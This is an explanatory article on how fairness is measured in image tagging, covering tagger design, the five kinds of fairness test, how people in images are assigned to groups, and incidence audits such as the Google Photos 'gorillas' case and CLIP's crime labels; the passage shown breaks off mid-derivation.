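# How fairness is measured in image tagging and computer vision

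## Image tagging and the five kinds of fairness test

Image tagging uses words to describe what stands out in an image: the objects, the setting, what people are doing and often who they are. Photo apps use tags to let people search their pictures for "beach" or "dogs". Other software turns tags into alt text, the short descriptions that blind and low-vision people rely on, and search engines use tags to find pictures with little useful text around them. Many pictures show people, and a tagger can treat some people differently from others. It may apply "nurse" to photographs of female doctors, describe men by their jobs and women by their looks, or have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

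Researchers have devised many numerical tests for such differences, usually called tests of "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted these tests into five kinds in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* and found that each kind rests on a different belief about what would be wrong. Two tests can therefore give conflicting results for the same tagger even if neither contains a mistake.

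### From picture to tags

A neural network called the backbone converts the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the model. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard families of backbone. Convolutional networks such as ResNet are good at detecting local patterns, while Vision Transformers relate distant parts of the image to one another. Developers usually pretrain either kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

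The model then computes a score for each of its tags. In one common design, each tag has its own list of numbers, the same length as the image's embedding. The score is the inner product of the two, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If x is the embedding of the image and w is the list for the tag "doctor", the score is s = w · x. Training adjusts the numbers in w so that s is high for images that people have marked "doctor" and low for the rest.

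Finally, a threshold turns scores into tags. Many taggers pass each score *s* through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and apply the tag if that value reaches the threshold. *OTTER* (Ouyang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sigmoid this way to get an independent probability for each tag, so "doctor", "woman" and "stethoscope" can all pass at once, whereas a single-label classifier would have to pick one.

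AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for Amazon's Rekognition service, gives an example in which a photograph of a coast is labelled "lighthouse" with 98.5% confidence, "rock" with 79.2% and "sea" with 75.1%. The customer receives all three labels at Rekognition's default threshold of 55%, but only "lighthouse" if they set the threshold at 80%. Rekognition also returns each label's ancestors, such as "vehicle" and "transportation" for "car", so tag counts partly reflect Amazon's hierarchy of labels.

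Raising the threshold removes wrong tags but also loses some right ones. Microsoft's Image Analysis service gives each tag a confidence score between 0 and 1 and lets the customer set the threshold. Microsoft suggests that a photo-sharing app might prefer few wrong tags, since those spoil searches, while an insurer processing claims might prefer to miss nothing and have a person remove the errors. Even if both use the same model, an audit of the app's set-up may not apply to the insurer's.

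Taggers also use context. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a "board", which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard in a street. Using context makes taggers more accurate overall, but Ouyang and colleagues warn that models built around such correlations can overfit to things that often occur together in the training data. If most of the training photographs with snowboards show men, a snowboard becomes evidence for the tag "man". Katzman and colleagues cite work in which systems described female snowboarders as men.

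### Matching images to any text

The design so far has a fixed list of tags, and adding a tag means collecting labelled examples and training again. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, removed that restriction with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings in the same space. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. After training, a user can type in any words, and the text encoder's embedding of them replaces w.

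The freedom to choose the words is also a freedom to change the fairness results, as Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, found. They gave CLIP photographs of members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label above a threshold. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. (The thresholds are so low because CLIP normally spreads its probability over the whole list.)

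The tag list affects the result as much as the threshold does. In a separate experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 photographs of faces into classes that included "criminal", "thief" and several animals. It put 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 into a crime-related or non-human class. When the researchers added a "child" class without changing the model, the figure fell to 14.7%. A tagger's fairness figure therefore depends on the tag list and threshold as well as the model, and it can't safely be quoted without all three.

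### Tagging in 2026

Fixed-list taggers remain in use, though general models that take in both images and text are replacing them for some tasks. Microsoft will retire the Image Analysis service in September 2028 and is directing customers to SigLIP (a CLIP-style model from Google), GPT models and a managed generative service. Google Photos uses Gemini models to answer questions such as what the user ate on a trip to Barcelona, and has kept the classic search for simple ones. In July, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that people who opted into the AI search can now switch between the two on the results page. A hybrid tagger that Ouyang and colleagues built at Huawei combines six fixed categories, such as "Life Moments", with tags that users create, such as "Wedding Planning".

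A multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, can tag images by itself. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of prompt: an open question about what is in the image, the same question with a list of permitted answers, and a separate yes-or-no question for each tag. The open question produced words outside the tag list, which are awkward to use for training other models. They compared the other two prompts on COCO, a standard set of photographs with 80 everyday categories, using the smaller of two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL. With the list, the model found 95% of the correct tags, but only 66% of the tags it gave were right. With yes-or-no questions, it found 92% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it gave were right.

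Xie and colleagues trace the difference to how the model generates text. Given a list, it produces tags one after another, each depending on the last, and where the picture is unclear it relies on which words tend to appear together. In one street scene it added a bus that was not there. The form of the question therefore partly determines which tags appear, as the threshold does in an older tagger, and associations from text can also influence the tags. This second effect seems to me more worrying for fairness, since "nurse" and "woman" also tend to appear together in text.

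Xie and colleagues also found that the model's tags were about 50% to 80% as good as people's, at as little as a thousandth of the cost. Tests that count errors need a ground truth, which is people's record of the tags each image should receive. If developers start using a model to produce the ground truth to save money, an audit will partly compare one model with another.

### What tags are for, and whom they can harm

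Katzman and colleagues distinguish image tagging from object recognition. Object recognition aims to identify every object in a picture, and its output often goes straight to another machine, as when a semi-autonomous car detects an obstacle and brakes. Tagging identifies what is salient, including actions, facial expressions and social groups as well as objects, and people usually read the tags.

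Engineers don't always use salience to separate tagging from object detection. Microsoft distinguishes the two by whether the service also returns the coordinates of a box around each object, and its tagger covers furniture and plants in the background. Xie and colleagues define tagging as finding *all* the relevant labels. Salience probably describes how people read tags better than it describes how engineers build taggers. It still matters for measurement, because it makes omissions hard to score. Katzman and colleagues imagine a photograph of suffragists marching that a system tags "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are correct, but they leave out the suffrage march, which is what the picture is about.

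Bad image tags mostly cause representational harm, which casts a social group in a worse light. In a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, Kate Crawford distinguished this from allocative (or allocational) harm, which occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. Katzman and colleagues argue that computer vision systems are less likely to cause allocative harm because people seldom use them to hand out jobs or loans. The systems produce descriptions, which affect what people believe about a group and so the standing of all its members, including those who never appear in a photograph. Among representational harms, Katzman and colleagues distinguish reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups.

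The boundary between these kinds of harm isn't sharp. Microsoft warns its customers against using the output directly to award or deny benefits, which suggests that some might. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which is about language systems, lists a further category, quality-of-service harm. It also says that definitions of representational harm are too loose to support good measurement, because "harm" sometimes means what a system does and sometimes the effect on the world. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, links 104 of them to representational harm and notes that many of the measures it collected fit more than one type of harm.

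### The five kinds

Katzman and colleagues grouped the tests by the belief that each needs in order to count as a test of fairness at all.

| Kind of test | What the researcher does | The belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for tags, images or pairings of the two that someone has listed in advance as problematic | Some tags, images and pairings are wrong in themselves and should not occur. |
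| Distribution | Compares how tags or images are spread across social groups | Different groups should not get different spreads of tags, even correct ones, because this casts the groups in different lights. |
| Performance | Compares how accurately the tagger works for each group | A tagger should work equally well for every group. |
| Perturbation | Changes one aspect of an image and checks whether the tags change | Some aspects of an image, such as a person's face, are no proper basis for some tags, such as an occupation. |
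| Internals | Examines the model's embeddings, or the regions of the image that most influenced a tag | A model should not rely on group membership, or on accidental correlations in its training data, to choose unrelated tags. |

The sentence in the distribution row is the best-known version of the belief, but the category also includes other tests. Some check whether a training set contains enough images of each group, out of concern that the tagger will work badly for groups that rarely appear in it. Others compare a model's training data with its output, on the belief that a model should not widen the differences already present in that data.

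Perturbation and internals tests share their premises, but perturbation tests examine a tagger's output, while internals tests examine its internal representations, such as embeddings. Anyone who can submit photographs to a commercial tagger can run a perturbation test on it, but testing its embeddings requires access that a service returning only tags doesn't provide.

The survey's scope limits how widely the scheme applies. Katzman and colleagues covered only quantitative methods and left qualitative ones for future work. They concentrated on studies that described themselves as measuring unfairness, bias or discrimination, and some of the tests they included came from other computer vision tasks.

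Some studies fit more than one of the five kinds of test. Katzman and colleagues cite a 2019 audit of commercial taggers, by Kyriakou and colleagues, under incidence, distribution and performance. They place a 2021 test by Steed and Caliskan under perturbation because it compares similar images of different groups, but it compares the images' embeddings, so it also seems to be an internals test. I would treat the scheme as a way to sort reasons for concern, several of which a single study can address.

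Some of those reasons conflict. A tagger that made no errors would pass every performance test, but if the photographs showed more male doctors than female ones, it could still fail a distribution test because it would apply "doctor" to men more often.

### One tagger, 1,000 photographs

To illustrate the conflict, suppose someone runs a tagger on 1,000 photographs of medical staff, 400 of women and 600 of men, with one person in each. Hospital records provide the ground truth about who is a doctor. We consider only the tag "doctor", and the threshold stays the same throughout.

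| | Tagged "doctor" | Not tagged "doctor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are doctors | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Women who are not doctors | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Men who are doctors | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Men who are not doctors | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Later sections compute different measures from these counts and reach different verdicts on the tagger.

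## How people in images are assigned to groups

The example of the 1,000 photographs depended on knowing which 400 showed women. Nearly every fairness measure needs this kind of information, called a group label, which records the social group a pictured person is assigned to. Photographs from the web rarely come with group labels, so researchers have to get them some other way. Errors in these labels can shrink, enlarge or even reverse the measured gap between groups.

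### Sources of group labels

The most direct method is to ask the people in the pictures. Only they can say how they identify, and nobody can check the answer by looking at a photograph. For this reason, Sony AI's FHIBE benchmark accepts the pronouns and ages its subjects report, as Hutiri and Hoag explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). But asking is expensive. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, add that datasets with self-reported labels tend to contain clean pictures, unlike many that a tagger processes in use. Self-reported labels can also be missing for some people. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), which covers fashion models from 2000 to 2024, has a self-reported ethnicity for only 66.2% of its records.

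Having annotators record the gender, age or skin tone they perceive in each picture is cheaper than collecting self-reports. Schumann and colleagues think the choice should depend on the question. Self-reports suit a study of how well a model works for people with particular identities, while annotators' labels suit a study of how it responds to people who look a particular way. A tagger's only input is pixels, so any difference in its tags must come from something visible in the pictures, which is a reason to prefer perceived labels even when self-reports are available. But a company's promise of equal service to women covers all women, whatever they look like, which is a reason to use self-reports.

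Classifiers take even less work. FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on a racially balanced set of about 108,000 images, predicts a person's gender, age range and race from their face. Its race output comes in a four-category version and a seven-category version, which uses White, Black, Latino or Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Researchers still have to decide how to use these outputs. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) counts a person as Black if either version labels them Black. Requiring both versions to agree would have produced the same number of Black people or fewer.

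Most classifiers that assign people to groups need to find a face first. Schumann and colleagues warn that face detection can work less well for some skin tones, which would leave the people most at risk of poor treatment out of the audit. Classifiers also learn from labels that people supplied, so their results still depend on the annotators' judgement.

Group labels can also come from captions and other records. Researchers often take a person's gender from a caption such as "a woman riding a bicycle", but captions rarely mention skin tone. Outside computer vision, analysts commonly infer race from surnames and addresses.

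### Skin tone scales

Many vision researchers label skin tone instead of race, arguing that racial categories differ between societies and that a vision model processes only what is visible. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed the annotators' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms for the tones, so they were still largely labelling race under another name. One of these used the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

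The most popular scale for classifying skin is the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It was based on hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as skin. Fitzpatrick began with four types and later added two darker ones to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say the six types still favour lighter skin.

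The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone alternative, which Google released in 2022. Annotators compare the person's skin with ten colour swatches and choose the closest. Much finer scales exist, such as the 36-shade von Luschan chart, but Schumann and colleagues argue that so many shades may overload annotators and reduce agreement.

Agreement on the Monk scale can look poor or excellent, depending on the statistic. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), Matias, Lobo and colleagues had one expert label 3,564 people and two other annotators label 1,000 of them, 100 for each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sampling every tone equally helps to produce such a high alpha, because it includes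 many easy distinctions between very light and very dark skin.

Whether a one-step disagreement matters depends on how the researcher uses the tone ratings. If they compare tones 1 to 5 with tones 6 to 10, a one-step disagreement can move someone at tone 5 into the other group, but not someone at tone 2.

Schumann and colleagues compared annotators' labels on the scale with Monk's own. Five annotators in each of Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines labelled pictures of 19 people in good and bad light. Their median label was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, but labels differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to place one person at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same person at tones 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators for a difficult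 picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. If all the annotators come from one country, a measured gap between skin-tone groups may partly reflect how people in that country see skin.

High agreement can also reflect annotators' shared expectations about race rather than the skin tone they see. In an experiment with 165 people in the United States, Barrett and colleagues found no significant difference between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales in how much annotators agreed with each other, but annotators agreed more about portraits than about pictures of skin without a full face. A face gives annotators more context, but it may also lead them to judge the person's race and adjust their skin tone rating to match.

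Software can avoid annotators altogether by measuring skin colour from the pixels. The usual formula is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b* is the color's position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°. If dimmer light lowers L* to 55 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to 18°, even though the person's skin hasn't changed.

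Matias and colleagues also object that the formula ignores the red–green part of colour. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses hue alongside lightness, which helps with that problem but not with lighting. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), controlled experiments show that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step. Matias and colleagues warn that a person at tone 10 may look like tone 3 under intense light. Annotators who can see the whole scene can at least partly allow for the lighting, which the formula can't do.

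### What wrong labels do to a gap

Of the 1,000 people in the example, 600 are doctors, 200 of them women and 400 men. The true positive rate is the share of images that receive a tag out of those that should. The tagger's rate is 75% for the women (150 of 200) and 90% for the men (360 of 400), a gap of 15 points.

Now suppose the group labels are wrong for a random 10% of each group. Twenty of the female doctors get the label "man", and 40 of the male doctors get the label "woman".

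| Label | Doctors with this label | Of these, tagged "doctor" | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" | 180 women + 40 men = 220 | 135 + 36 = 171 | 77.7% |
| "Man" | 360 men + 20 women = 380 | 324 + 15 = 339 | 89.2% |

The gap has shrunk to 11.5 points, although the tagger is the same. Each labelled group is now a mixture, which pulls the two rates together. When the labelling errors have nothing to do with whether the tagger succeeds, the size of the effect is

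measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1),

where p is the share of people labelled "woman" who are women, and q is the share of people labelled "man" who are men. In the example p is 180/220 and q is 360/380, so the measured gap is about 77% of the true one. The errors do more damage to the smaller group: 18% of the doctors labelled "woman" are men, while only 5% of those labelled "man" are women. Random errors of this kind make a tagger look fairer than it is.

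Real errors in group labels usually depend on a person's appearance. Suppose the labelling software and the tagger both treat short hair as a sign that someone is a man, and the tagger also associates men with doctors. The women mislabelled as men will then tend to be the ones the tagger correctly tags "doctor", and those correct tags will be counted in the results for men.

In this example, labels that are 90% accurate can produce any result from a 41-point gap in men's favour to a 2-point gap in women's. If the tagger got all 20 mislabelled women right and missed all 40 mislabelled men, the rates become 130/220 = 59% for "women" and 380/380 = 100% for "men". If it missed all the mislabelled women and got all the mislabelled men right, the rates are 190/220 = 86% and 320/380 = 84%. Blurred photographs could push the result in this second direction, if the software guesses "man" when a face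 is unclear and the tagger misses doctors in the same pictures.

The same problem occurs in audits outside computer vision. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that using race inferred from surnames and addresses can distort an analysis of discrimination even when the labels seem highly accurate. Empirical studies that use such labels have often overestimated disparities, whereas random errors in the example would lead to underestimates.

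Wrong group labels also make it harder to make a model fairer. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports that, in experiments on tabular data, existing methods for training fairer models left larger disparities as the share of randomly changed group labels rose.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Published accuracy figures suggest that classifiers make more errors on some racial groups than on others. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a huge collection of web images, cites figures showing that the FairFace classifier identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces. DeepFace, another widely used classifier, reached 68% accuracy on FairFace's dataset.

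In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested FairFace on photographs of real people and found it 97% accurate for gender and about 90% accurate for race with only four racial categories. FairFace had done much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so the researchers merged these with Middle Eastern faces into a group called "Others".

Wei and colleagues then asked 19 people to judge the race of generated faces. The raters' answers matched the race in the prompt for 96% of Asian faces, 97% of Black faces and 89% of White faces, but they labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern". Wei and colleagues conclude that these groups are hard to judge from pictures and that the problem isn't specific to FairFace. The image generators may instead have failed to draw the groups distinctly. Either way, an audit with an "Others" category can't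 report separately how a system treats Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people.

A check from October 2026 gives much higher figures. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) asked two image generators for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept the images in which a detector found the right number of faces, 1,832 faces in total, and treated the race and gender in the prompt as the correct labels.

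| Classifier | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

The three classifiers also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. This agreement supports the accuracy figures less strongly than Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest. They regard it as an independent check because different people built the three tools, but separately built classifiers can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar photographs and similar human judgements. For example, all three might label a short-haired woman "man".

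The generated faces may also have been unusually easy to assign to groups. An image generator asked for a Black woman may produce a face that fits the stereotype, whereas real people often don't. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* says that nobody can verify the group of a generated face in practice.

Despite CLIP's good result, using it to label groups in an audit is risky because many taggers also use CLIP or models like it. If an auditor did so for one of these taggers, errors in the group labels would be correlated with errors in the tags.

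A better test is to compare a classifier's labels with what people report about themselves. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* did this for about 4,400 human models, and its results for ethnicity were in line with the 75.5% to 97% that FairFace's developers had reported.

Many studies do much less checking. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), one person checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 of 8,100 generated images and agreed with 48. The paper acknowledges that this is a weak check, but argues that classifier error is very unlikely to explain its main result, that 76.4% of the faces were male against a baseline of 50%. That seems reasonable for a difference of 26 points, but would be much less convincing for a difference of three or four.

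### Whether a picture can show gender or race

These accuracy figures all depend on each picture having a right answer. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, disputes this for gender. Keyes examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition. More than 90% of them treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate discrimination against trans people*. Of the papers that focused specifically on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

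Transgender people contradict these assumptions, so a system built on such assumptions has no correct way to classify many transgender people. Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial face analysis services in 2019. According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), the services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all. More training photographs wouldn't solve the second problem, because the services' list of possible answers doesn't include non-binary genders. Even with a longer list, a photograph may not show a person's gender if gender is a matter of how people identify.

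Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is a relationship produced by institutions and history. The race someone is assigned can depend on who keeps the record. One of their examples is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The investigation relied on a Florida county's records of race, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had assigned race.

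Both papers also object to the effects of using the labels. Each audit that sorts faces into "male" and "female", or into four races, makes the categories look more natural. Katzman and colleagues list this effect, called reifying social groups, as a harm in itself. Abdu (2023) describes fairness researchers as taking part in racial classification alongside older institutions such as the state.

The stronger of the critique's two claims seems to be that a photograph doesn't reveal identity. Hanna and colleagues support the other claim, that measurement entrenches the categories, mainly with history, including the role of racial statistics in eugenics and colonial rule. That history is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much auditing an image tagger today affects people's beliefs about race.

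A common argument for collecting demographic data is that people can't correct a disparity they haven't measured. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) argues that important biases would be undetectable without measurement by race, and describes a system already in use that measures racial disparities without exposing individuals' data. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) set out the risks of collecting demographic data and doubt that enough data and clever methods can overcome discrimination.

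The two sides partly agree, because Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring race is important for finding out whether a system works worse for some groups. They oppose a proposal to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm would find in data on segregation. They argue that race still has power in society and that people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. The same objection applies to skin tone if researchers use it as a complete substitute for race.

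Most of the compromises redefine what the label means. *Newer Is Not Fairer* says that its labels describe perceived gender presentation, not self-identified gender. Wei and colleagues write of "male-coded" faces, a term that is easier to defend for generated images because they show no real person. These labels avoid a false claim about identity, but because they have only two options, they can't be used to measure how a system treats non-binary people. FHIBE records the pronouns and ancestry that its subjects report, but this isn't possible for the millions of existing photographs whose subjects can't be contacted.

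The way people are assigned to groups matters more for some fairness tests than for others. Katzman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of test, which need different group labels and make different assumptions about groups.

| Kind of test | Group labels it needs | What it assumes about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | None for tags that would be wrong on any image. Pairings, such as an animal tag on a picture of Black people, require knowing who is in the picture. | Someone can say in advance which tags are offensive for which groups. |
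| Distribution | One for each pictured person | People fall into groups that a researcher can count separately, and there is a suitable standard for comparing them, such as equal shares. |
| Performance | One for each pictured person, as well as the ground truth for the tags | The groups are distinct enough to have separate error rates. If the tag is itself a group, such as "woman", each picture has a correct answer. |
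| Perturbation | A decision about which visible change represents a change of group | Changing a feature such as the face or hair changes the group a person appears to belong to, and leaves the image otherwise comparable. |
| Internals | Example images for each group, unless the test only maps which parts of an image influenced a tag | The examples represent the group, and membership corresponds to some pattern in the embeddings. |

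## Counting forbidden tags and pairings

An incidence test counts how often items on a list of forbidden tags, images or pairings occur. If k of n images receive a listed tag, the incidence is k/n, and the only acceptable value is zero. The test needs no second group for comparison.

A researcher can search a tagger's vocabulary, its training data or its output, and the results may differ. A slur can stay in the vocabulary for years without ever being applied to a photograph. Even if the vocabulary contains only ordinary words, some of them can be insulting when used to tag people.

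Some tags, such as racial slurs, are wrong on any image, so a researcher can find them by reading the tag list without looking at any pictures. Other tags are harmless words that no photograph can support. Nobody can see from a picture that someone is honest or a philanthropist, so the image gives no evidence for either tag, even when the tag is accurate. Katzman and colleagues cite studies that treat emotion and physical attractiveness in the same way. Emotion seems a borderline case, since a photograph can show a smile but not whether the person is happy.

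A third sort of tag is wrong only on certain images. "Gorilla" is the right tag for a photograph of a gorilla but is a racist insult on a photograph of a Black person.

### Google Photos and the gorillas

In June 2015, soon after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. Two former employees later blamed a shortage of Black people in the training photographs and said that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

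The block was still in place more than two years later. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters loaded 40,000 images into the app and searched for animals. It found pandas and poodles, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

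By 2023 those two had also stopped working. The New York Times tried 44 images and found that Google Photos could locate cats, kangaroos and lemurs but no monkeys or apes. Apple's app couldn't find monkeys or apes either, though a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, which has the word printed on it. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Both tests predate the Gemini search that Google Photos now offers, so they don't show how the new search handles these words.

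### ImageNet's person categories

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, ran an incidence test on ImageNet's vocabulary. ImageNet took its 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which describe people, from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. When ImageNet's creators built it in 2009, they removed the categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive or derogatory, but many slurs had no such mark and stayed in.

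Yang and colleagues, who include two of those creators, first asked 12 graduate students to flag every category that was offensive or "sensitive", meaning it could offend if misapplied. The students didn't grade severity, because the aim was to exclude anything that might be inappropriate. Crowd workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easily each brought a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues recommended training models only on those that averaged at least 4.

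| Verdict | Categories | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "Hobbyist", "vegetarian", "bookworm" |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | "Skier", "cashier", "beekeeper" |

The second step measured something slightly different from what a tagger needs. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because raters thought of a daughter they knew, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

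Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on the easy-to-picture ones and 53.0% on the others, where random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. A model can therefore learn to apply a tag that photographs don't support. They give the example of "Bahamian". Nobody can reliably tell from a picture that a person is Bahamian, but an image search for the word returns people in traditional Bahamian costume, and a model can learn to recognize the costume. High accuracy on such a tag may only mean that the test photographs contain the same stereotype as the training photographs.

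ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories, slightly more than the 2,674 in the audit. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 images from the removed categories still in the dataset under other labels, some of which were worse. Pictures once labelled "cover girl" were now labelled "G-string". The surviving categories included "friend" and "stranger", which describe relationships that a picture can't establish. Of the 65 published models they surveyed, 20 were trained after the cleaned version was released, and only one used it.

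### Crime and animal labels in CLIP

The best-known incidence test on a model's output is the 2021 face-sorting experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. CLIP had to assign each face from the FairFace dataset to a single class. Fourteen classes combined a race with a gender. The researchers added four non-human classes ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

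CLIP put 4.9% of the faces into a non-human class. It put 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women into a crime-related one. The rates also varied by race:

| Race in FairFace | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

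White faces received the most crime labels, so someone who checked only whether Black people fared worst would find nothing wrong in that column. An incidence test counts both the rate of nearly 25% for White faces and the 16.4% rate for Black faces as failures, because no face is evidence of a crime. Black faces received the most non-human labels. The group matters more here because racists have long likened Black people to apes, which makes the pairing more demeaning to them.

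The choice of harmless labels also affects the results, as it did when the "child" class was added. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) kept the seven offensive labels but replaced all the others with "human being". OpenAI's CLIP then associated nearly 87% of the faces with an offensive label, compared with roughly a fifth at most in the 2021 experiment. The photographs were different too, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

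Later models do much better on the animal labels than on the crime labels. The best models in *DataComp* (2023), a project on building better training sets, gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of any group but still labelled a significant proportion of people as criminal.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, found a similar split when they tested 14 open versions of CLIP on 597 studio portraits. As the training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs of images and texts, the models became less likely to choose an ape label and more likely to choose "criminal". The larger models' probability of labelling a Black man "criminal" rose by 65% with the bigger training set, while the smaller models' fell by 20%. Part of the shift may be arithmetic, because the probabilities of the eight labels have to add up to 100%. If the probability of "gorilla"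 falls, the probability of at least one other label must rise, and "human being" was the only harmless label.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, October 2026) tested SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of an image matching a phrase rather than assigning labels. The researchers showed it grids of four synthetic people who differed only in race and gave it phrases for things that weren't in the image. "The monkey" made it highlight the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often than "the dog" did, and crime words did so 9.2 points more often than occupations. Four other models, including SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, showed no such link for crime words.

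SteerViT's highlighting always adds up to 100% across the image, so it highlights some part of the image even when nothing fits. CLIP has the same limitation when every face must be assigned to one of the listed classes. A tagger that applies only tags above a threshold can leave a face untagged, so forced-choice results probably overstate how often such a tagger would produce the offending word. They can still show which associations a model has learned.

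### What a count of zero shows

Suppose an auditor runs the tagger from the earlier example on its 1,000 photographs of medical staff and finds no animal tags. The true rate may still be above zero. If each image independently has a probability p of receiving such a tag, the probability that all n images escape is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

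(1 − p)^n = 0.05

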